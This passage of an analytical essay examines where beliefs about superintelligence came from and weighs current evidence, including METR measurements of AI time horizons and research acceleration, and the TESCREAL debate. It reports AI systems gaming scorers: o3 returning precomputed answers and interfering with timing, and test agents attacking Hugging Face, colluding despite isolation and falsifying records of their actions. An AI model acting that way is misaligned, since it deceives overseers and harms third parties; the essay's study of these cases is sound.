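Some accelerationists want AI to serve people, and others would accept it replacing humanity, as Hugo de Garis's Cosmists did. Verdon wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and argued that humans would never have evolved if earlier species had feared their own offshoots. But the first humans did not have to kill any apes in order to evolve, and people can value their own lives without believing they are the centre of the universe.

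Critics also worry that machines might replace humans and feel nothing. Verdon answered that such "zombie" intelligences would have an evolutionary disadvantage. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identifies this as a central point of disagreement. Verdon gave no evidence for this claim, and nobody knows whether consciousness makes a machine more competitive.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, is the most eminent advocate of succession. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that digital intelligences or augmented humans will inevitably take over. He reasoned that no government speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain the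 most resources and power. He replied to those who find this horrifying that people may choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

The lack of a common government is a serious obstacle to stopping AI, but countries have limited other dangerous technologies without one. The claim about power is weaker, because it assumes that the machines will pursue resources for themselves and that people will let them keep what they get. Pride in one's offspring also usually depends on how they behave.

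Land visited San Francisco early in 2026. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), which first appeared in *The New Yorker*, reports that the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney hosted about a hundred people at a mansion to hear him. Some who questioned him afterwards said they worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney. This shows that people who build AI are curious about Land, but not that his views guide their companies. Many of the questioners seemed unsure what to think.

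By September 2026 the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal was warning in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that such beliefs had moved well beyond the fringe. Maréchal (2026) pointed to SpaceX's flotation that June, when the company's pitch to investors relied heavily on the imminent arrival of superintelligence. She objected in particular to the idea that building it as fast as possible is a moral imperative. Her evidence shows how far the expectation of superintelligence has spread, but it doesn't establish Land's influence, since a company can expect superintelligence and hope to profit from it without having read him.

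At the San Francisco gathering, the musician Grimes told Land she felt an urge "to make it stop and see beauty more". She asked whether anyone could direct self-improving machines towards human ends. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". It might, but a machine that persuasive could presumably also convince her of the opposite, so her agreement would not show that he was right.

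## Which present assumptions were inherited, and what supports them now

Accelerationists and AI safety advocates disagree about how fast to build superintelligence, but many on both sides expect much the same things of it. Their arguments depend mostly on six assumptions. For each one, the table gives the earliest clear statement among the writers discussed so far, how the assumption reached the people who hold it now, and how well supported it is today.

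| Assumption | Earliest clear statement | Kind of link | Who holds it today | Present support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can exceed human intelligence | Butler, 1863 | Documented influence: Turing cited Butler, and Good worked with Turing | Both camps | Strong where answers are easy to check, weaker for judgement |
| Machines can speed up their own improvement | Good, 1959, after fiction of the 1930s | Documented influence, through Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Both camps | Fair evidence of a speed-up, none yet of a runaway |
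| A capable machine may pursue its given goal against people's wishes | Wiener, 1960 | Documented influence, through Russell | Mainly AI safety | Strong for limited cases, unsettled for catastrophic ones |
| Death is a technical problem | Fedorov, before 1900 | Mostly independent invention or later adoption, with Prisco an exception | Transhumanists in both camps | Some for ageing, very little for reviving the dead |
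| The far future outweighs the present | Parfit, 1984 | Documented influence, through Bostrom | Much of AI safety, some accelerationists | Depends on ethical premises |
| Evolution or history tends towards more mind | Condorcet, 1795, for history | Mostly a shared background | Mainly accelerationists | Weak as a law of nature |

Researchers can now use measurements to test most of the content of the first four assumptions. The last two are partly factual but rest mainly on ethics and the philosophy of history.

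### Machines that outdo people

No known physical law stops intelligence at the human level. The human brain is limited by the energy a person gets from food and by the size of the birth canal, and a data centre has neither limit. A ceiling at exactly the human level is therefore unlikely, although engineers would still have to work out how to exceed that level.

The better evidence comes from tests in which METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives models and skilled people the same tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models usually match or beat the people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

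Models do less well on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

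The unevenness probably comes from how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may be less general than it looks. A superintelligence would also have to excel at tasks that no program can score. No public model does that yet, but it is much harder to argue that none ever will than it was two years ago.

 

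### Machines that speed up their own improvement

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds with a given reliability. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours succeeds at about half the tasks that take an expert two hours. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of the leading models at about 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

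Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress, though perhaps less than they think. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks in between.

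The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

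Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also vary in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

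A rising horizon also does not show its cause. Companies have been buying more chips and hiring more people as well as using AI, and only the use of AI is self-improvement. Evidence about the cause has to come from research on AI itself.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on whether a newer model speeds up AI research more than an older one. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes it likely that the model caused the difference. But this was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured result, which is the kind of work that suits AI best.

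In the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of the ordinary research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

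The work that people still have to do limits how much automation can speed up research. Suppose agents could do 46 per cent of a laboratory's work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed. The work would take 54 per cent as long, so research would go 1.85 times as fast, and no improvement in the automated part could raise that figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September instalment, likewise warned that the least automatable tasks become the bottlenecks. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to intervene. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures.

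The strongest evidence of an actual acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

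Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

People interpret these results differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects superintelligence to go badly, argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The writer Ramez Naam thinks such extrapolations don't hold for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared a projected horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability with the companies' own data. His central estimate was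 about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and his estimate for Google was about 9 minutes, so the projection was 133 and 177 times as long.

Naam's comparison is a useful corrective, but it does not show that progress is slow. Employees give agents vague or impossible jobs, which lowers the success rate, and requiring 80 per cent reliability gives heavy weight to occasional failures. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher days if checking its work is quick. OpenAI's success rate on its two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in about seven months.

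Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. He may have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which would be consistent with the October report. Where the two accounts conflict, the report deserves more weight because it was based on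 a measured rate rather than an impression.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether Good's intelligence explosion will happen. AI now speeds up some AI research, as he predicted, but an explosion requires each gain to produce further gains at least as large in proportion, and one doubling of the pace doesn't show whether that will happen. Comparing the gains is also difficult. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature.

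### Machines that pursue the wrong goal

Wiener's worry that machines would carry out an imitation of their owners' purpose is no longer hypothetical. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to get a high score without doing the job, if that is possible. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR described a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. The model instead found the answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), a review of GPT-5's reasoning also found many cases of cheating.

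The most serious known case began in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that some 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible. They looked for a way to pass by deceiving the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. METR judged that their main motive for the attack was to understand the scorer, not to steal the answers.

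OpenAI wanted to learn how well the agents could do a security task, but the agents pursued the score meant to measure this. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work, so they had not misunderstood their instructions. At least one judged the activity malicious and did not take part. The agents also studied how to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined.

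Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid correction. The agents' behaviour gives this some support, because they sought access and hid evidence to achieve an ordinary goal, with no apparent desire for power. Even if Arthur Samuel was right in his reply to Wiener that a machine has no will of its own, that would not have protected Hugging Face from the agents.

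METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though it said these tools were often unreliable. The investigation also did not trace the behaviour to its origin. The Decoder reports that METR now wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether a developer's remedies address the cause.

Such incidents fall far short of human extinction. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

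An accelerationist could point out that OpenAI learned from its failure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release and tightened its monitoring. People can evidently correct machines this capable. The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence that they can correct them in time, because METR could not establish why so many agents' runs ended on 12 July, when the attack began to wind down.

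### Death, the distant future and the direction of evolution

The claim that death is a technical problem is most plausible for ageing. In 2009, researchers at three American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment began at about 20 months, late in a mouse's life. The age by which nine-tenths of the animals had died rose by 9 per cent in males and 14 per cent in females. Nobody has shown the same in people, and a trial that did so would take decades.

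Ending ageing would not end death. A healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country has roughly one chance in a thousand of dying within a year. If that risk never rose, people would live about another thousand years on average before dying from an accident, infection or murder. Uploading might offer more protection, but nobody has yet emulated a human mind. It also could not revive most of the long dead, because the information needed to do so is gone.

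Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars brought the far future into this debate, and Bostrom quoted it at length in a 2013 article. Evidence can help answer some of the questions the argument depends on, such as how likely extinction is and whether the risk would fall after this century, but it can't settle how much a possible life in the year 10,000 should count against a child's life now.

If a machine has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is about 82 million. That would justify great caution even for someone who gives future generations no weight. The far future matters more for deciding how long a delay to accept, because a long delay harms people who are ill or old now.

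The belief that evolution tends towards more mind is partly based on fact, since the size of the largest brains on Earth has increased over hundreds of millions of years. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that such growth can happen without any tendency towards it. Life began near the minimum possible complexity, so it had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler. Suppose a lineage gains or loses one unit of brain size at each step with equal chance, except that it must gain one whenever it is at zero. Its average brain size is about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000, although nothing favours bigger brains. Bacteria have thrived without brains, and the sea squirt loses most of its simple brain when it becomes a stationary adult.

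Natural selection may well have favoured intelligence in some lineages, including ours, so Gould's model may be incomplete. But it does show that a rising record is poor evidence of a law. Human knowledge grows more reliably than brains do because people write it down, but this depends on institutions that people can neglect or destroy. Anyone who treats the rise of machine minds as history's next stage is adding a judgement about where history should go.

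### What people outside these traditions believe

In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Prince Harry; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

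Few of these people have any known connection with the Extropians, let alone with Fedorov. They evidently think superintelligence is possible enough to be worth banning, though signing the statement doesn't show how soon they expect it. They may not have reached that view independently. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, and one of the institute's founders, Jaan Tallinn, had long given money to Yudkowsky's organisation.

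Companies racing to build the technology also accept that it is dangerous. OpenAI has written that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

AI researchers as a group are less certain. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 per cent of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters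 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel estimated when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median expert gave a fairly distant date, 2050.

Expectations are higher inside the companies. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) found that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how much more capable it would become. Staff know more about unreleased models, but they also chose to work at these companies, and their savings often depend on AI's progress.

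Many people outside these traditions have come to fear superintelligent machines without accepting that the far future outweighs the present. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, which Our World in Data reported, 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But most of the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought extinction unlikely this century and did not treat preventing it as a top priority.

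## Whether the origin of an idea bears on its truth

A small circle of transhumanists passed on the best-known arguments for worrying about superintelligent machines, and several critics treat this history as a reason to distrust the arguments.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term to a 1934 book by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Her oldest example of the temptation to reason this way is Xenophanes, an early Greek philosopher, who remarked that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods like horses. The remark makes Greek religion look foolish, but the gods could still have human bodies.

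Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and fled to Istanbul. There he wrote that how people arrive at a theory is a separate question from how they justify it. Srinivasan says he apparently wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories for their "Jewish origin". Relativity was one of these theories, but Einstein's ancestry had no effect on the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919.

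In his 2008 essay *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky found it odd to call judging a belief by its origin a fallacy, because a belief's causes determine how reliable it is. People trust a chess program's move because they know how the program searches, even if they cannot check the search. But he argued that origins stop mattering once there is enough direct evidence. The chemist August Kekulé said he first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, and chemists have since confirmed the structure so thoroughly that the dream is irrelevant. Where the evidence is thinner, Yudkowsky advised people to be suspicious if they find that a source was unreliable but everything they took from it still seems right.

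The advice applies to Yudkowsky himself. He gave up his early belief that greater intelligence brings better values, but still expected superintelligence, an idea he had found in Vernor Vinge's writing.

### Testimony that carries no information

A debunking argument makes a more modest claim than the genetic fallacy. It says that a belief is unjustified, though possibly true, because whatever produced it would have produced it anyway. Probability theory makes this precise. When a tradition asserts something, a listener should update like this:

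odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the assertion if the claim is true ÷ chance of the assertion if it is false)

Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that engineers will build a superintelligence this century. They then learn that a movement that has long hoped for greater minds asserts the claim. If the movement would have asserted it whether or not it was true, the assertion is equally likely in both cases, so the probability stays at 10 per cent. Now suppose that a test unconnected with the movement gives a result four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This result multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, and raises the probability to 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

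The same arithmetic limits what debunking can achieve. If someone counted the movement's support for the claim as four-to-one evidence and then learns that it was no evidence at all, they should lower their probability from 31 per cent to 10, and no further. Most traditions' claims also depend at least slightly on what is true. If members of this one would assert the claim nine times in ten when it is true and six times in ten when it is false, their support raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 14.

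When people believe a claim because of the same source, their beliefs are not independent evidence for it. The table is again based on a starting probability of 10 per cent and the assumption that each person's evidence favours the claim by four to one.

| People who assert the claim | Each has separate evidence | All repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% |
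| 5 | 99% | 31% |

The list of famous names on the 2025 statement against superintelligence is weaker evidence than it looks, because its organisers had ties to Yudkowsky's institute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio know from their own research how neural networks learn, so their opinions add some evidence. Prince Harry's signature is some evidence of public support but very little evidence about machines.

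The evaluators at METR are also insiders, since their organisation grew out of a nonprofit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. But other people have reanalysed METR's data and found similar growth rates. OpenAI had no obvious motive to invent an attack by its own agents on another company, so it would have been unlikely to admit to one that hadn't happened.

### When an influence is a reason for doubt

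People usually know that their upbringing or friends influenced them, but seldom know how likely their tradition was to be wrong. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asked when such influence should worry them. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups had the same arguments. Because Cohen had thought the two universities equally good, he had reason to fear that he was the one who was wrong.

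Vavova also imagined an experiment in which a volunteer watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy and becomes convinced that it works. The researchers then tell her that they hid messages in the video for half the volunteers, and that everyone who received the messages found the data compelling. She cannot reply that pet therapy works and so she must have been in the half who received no messages, because that assumes what is in doubt. Vavova puts the volunteer's chance of having received the messages at 50 per cent. It is probably somewhat higher, since every volunteer who received them was convinced and perhaps only some of the others were.

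Vavova concluded that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. She rejected the stricter rule that people must first prove their own reliability, which nobody could do for all their beliefs at once. By her principle, a researcher who came to believe in AI risk through the Extropian mailing list need not give up that belief merely because a different list might have led to a different one. Giving it up would require some sign that the list misled its members.

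Signs of wishful thinking count most heavily against the hope of defeating death. People who long to live for centuries, or to see a dead parent again, have a strong motive to overrate cryonics and uploading. Few people want to believe that a machine will kill them, but the fear can still appeal to those who like to think their own work might save the world.

Srinivasan doubts that debunkers can prove their case. Suppose a debunker says that knowledge has to come from a method that could not easily have led to error, and that a feminist fails this test because she would have thought otherwise with a different education. The feminist will reply that she reached her view by reflecting on women's experience, not simply by accepting what she was taught. To decide which description of her method is right, they would already have to agree on whether her view is right. Srinivasan also notes that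 people who trained recently in philosophy at Oxford are especially likely to hold the debunker's principle about knowledge, so by the debunker's own reasoning they should drop it.

She grants that debunkers can make believers admit, uncomfortably, that they must think themselves lucky to have the history they do. This is sometimes easy to admit, as with William Paley, who believed that God had designed living things. He died four years before Darwin was born, and anyone born later can say exactly which evidence he lacked. Claims about what AI systems can do are similar, because doubters and believers can look at the same test results. It is harder to say what evidence someone lacks if they do not think that trillions of unborn people outweigh the living.

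### Heaven and the machine

The German philosopher Karl Löwith gave the classic version of the charge that modern hopes are religion in disguise. In *Meaning in History* (1949), he argued that Condorcet, Comte and Marx took from Jewish and Christian faith the expectation that history is heading towards a fulfilment, and replaced God's providence with progress. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a similar argument about robotics in a 2008 article, *Apocalyptic AI*. He compared Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others with ancient apocalyptic writers and found that both groups believed the present world is deeply flawed, a perfect one will replace it, and people will need new bodies to live there.

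An essay for the Social Science Research Council draws on Geraci and adds that in these stories upheaval must come before paradise. That would be good evidence of borrowing, since nothing in computer science suggests that disaster must precede success. Moravec's idea of moving minds into new bodies is weaker evidence, because an engineer who believed that minds are patterns could think of it without scripture. But the main argument about AI risk doesn't include this upheaval. Yudkowsky and Bostrom treat extinction as a permanent end that they want to prevent, rather than a stage on the way to paradise.

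Hans Blumenberg replied to Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), where he pointed out that in Christian teaching the end of the world breaks into history from outside, whereas progress comes from what people do within it. He also found other sources for the idea of progress, including astronomy, in which one generation's observations help later ones correct their theories. Condorcet fits Blumenberg's account well, because he rested his case for the growth of knowledge on better notation and better schools. Fedorov fits Löwith's, because he openly kept the Christian goal of resurrection and changed only who would carry it out.

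Blumenberg thought modern thinkers had inherited mainly questions from Christianity. It had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. When Christianity's answer lost authority, the question remained, and new ideas "reoccupied" the place of the old answer. On this view, someone who looks to engineers for rescue from death is giving a new answer to an old question, and the question's age is no evidence for or against the answer.

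He also thought that progress had been a modest and well-supported idea until people stretched it to explain all of history. Claims about AI can be stretched in the same way. METR's measurements are evidence of how fast models are improving at certain tasks, but they are not evidence that the universe has been developing towards machine minds.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a different charge about origins, that the movements they call TESCREAL descend from eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of an intelligence explosion), modern Cosmism, rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future are among the most important concerns in ethics). In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race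 to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym began as shorthand, because listing every movement each person belonged to had made their joint paper unmanageable.

Gebru and Torres published the paper in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Its argument, as summarised by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, goes roughly like this:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six movements are closely tied to it, so all seven share an ancestry in eugenics.
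2. The movements also share members and funders.
3. They share values and expectations, including a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, a preoccupation with IQ, and discriminatory attitudes like those of the early eugenicists.
4. Rich supporters have put these ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).
5. The race does harm. It produces systems that nobody can test properly, uses enormous resources, lets companies avoid accountability, and allows them to pass off their work as safety research.
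6. Researchers should therefore build systems with a well-defined purpose instead.

There is good evidence for the second step. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects the paper's figures on funding. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and invested in DeepMind after its founders approached him around the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within a year or so of its founding. Some links are looser. For example, Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant under Elon Musk's xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

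The claim that ideas about machine superintelligence descend from eugenics is much less secure. Gebru calls the link between AGI and eugenics "direct", and cites Ben Goertzel's wish to build a "transhuman AGI". This connects AGI with transhumanism, but the further link to eugenics depends mainly on Julian Huxley, and Max More says he did not get even the word "transhumanism" from Huxley. Samuel Butler described machines that would surpass humans in 1863, before Francis Galton had published anything on inherited talent. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not mention heredity. Transhumanists have claimed eugenicists such as Haldane and Huxley as forerunners, so there is a real connection, but much of it was made in retrospect.

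*TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, adds nineteenth-century Russian cosmism to the movement's roots. The only well-documented route from cosmism to a leading AGI researcher runs through Giulio Prisco to Goertzel, and very little cosmist thought reached Goertzel that way.

The fourth step is a causal claim, and there are competing explanations. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that companies revived the term "AGI" in the 2010s and made it central to their marketing. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* attributes talk of superintelligence to the power of the people who engage in it. The Chinese company DeepSeek also says it is pursuing AGI, and no known evidence ties its founders to the Extropians. Transhumanists helped start the race to build AGI, as the founding of DeepMind shows, but profit and rivalry would probably keep it going even if they all changed their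 minds.

### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply published in the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Ozy Brennan agrees that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen disagree about almost all AI policy, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would strike a medieval peasant as having much in common.

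Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and some donate a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets while working to prevent pandemics. People in these movements discuss alarming thought experiments, such as accepting certain deaths for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, but Brennan says they mostly treat these as paradoxes to solve. Brennan thinks the dispute with Torres is really about facts, because whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years.

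This is largely right, but Brennan goes too far in saying that the philosophy hardly affects the disagreement. Bostrom's arithmetic about delay shows that the philosophy can lengthen an acceptable wait from one year to ten million. Brennan also says later in the essay that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like, which contradicts the claim that it is about facts.

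Torres's later entry argues that other critics deal with the consequences of the AGI race, such as deepfakes and the exploitation of workers, while the TESCREAL framework deals with its "root causes". This distinction would matter if removing the ideology would stop the race, but the rival explanations make that doubtful. Other critics have since made arguments that do not depend on the genealogy. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres, but it also argues that researchers disagree so much about what AGI is that the goal has divided the field. Nathalie Maréchal objected in 2026 to treating speed as a moral duty.

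### Ancestry, morals and danger

The moral charge against these movements rests partly on their intellectual origins and partly on what their members have said and done. Globaia reports that leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence in 1996. In 2023, Bostrom apologised for and repudiated a racist message he had sent to the list. Torres says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that would have deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* makes a similar charge against parts of the technology industry.

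These are serious charges against particular people, and they would be just as serious if none of those people had ever heard of Galton, so the ancestry of their ideas adds little. California's eugenics programme sterilised people by force until 1979, whereas most transhumanists want adults to choose their own enhancements. Torres argues that such "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. It might, for instance if employers came to expect enhanced workers, but that depends on future labour markets and laws. A scheme like Tsiolkovsky's, to remove whole peoples for the good of their atoms, is wrong because of what it would do to those peoples.

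The harms in the paper's fifth step do not depend on where the ideas came from either. Workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters, according to Globaia. In 2022 Meta withdrew the demonstration of its science model Galactica after three days because it had produced confident-sounding nonsense for users. Gebru and Torres are right that a system meant to do everything is very hard to test, since engineers cannot list the conditions it will operate under. AI safety researchers, whom Gebru and Torres criticise, share this concern.

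The TESCREAL argument does not help settle whether AI is dangerous. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces AI's boosters and its doomers to common origins. If those origins refuted what the two camps believe, they would refute both the claim that AGI will probably kill everyone and the claim that it probably will not. A critic could answer that both camps are wrong to expect AGI at all, but the evidence about that now comes mostly from tests of existing systems.

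### Failed dates

Failed predictions might seem to discredit the tradition more directly than its origins do. I. J. Good, Alexander Bolonkin and Dmitry Itskov all made predictions that did not come true by the dates they gave. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon also wrote, wrongly, in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. According to Globaia, Yudkowsky once predicted the singularity for 2025, and inflated promises led to the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed.

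Forecasters who always say "within thirty years" will say it a century before the event as readily as a decade before, so their dates carry almost no information. We should therefore trust them less about timing, and also about whether the event will ever happen. But their failed forecasts are not strong evidence that it won't, just as the many failed flying machines before 1903 were not strong evidence that aircraft were impossible.

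Failed predictions of extinction differ from other failed predictions because nobody can live to see one come true. Anyone alive will therefore find that every past prediction failed, whether the danger was small or large. Smaller disasters and narrow escapes are better evidence of the danger because people survive to count them.

Sceptics have also been wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the weakness of chess programs in 1965 and lost to one in 1967. Gebru and Torres wrote in 2024 that attempts to build AGI had been largely unsuccessful, shortly before the rapid gains that METR has measured. Both sides have poor records, so current measurements deserve more weight than anyone's reputation.

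### Which possibilities get a hearing

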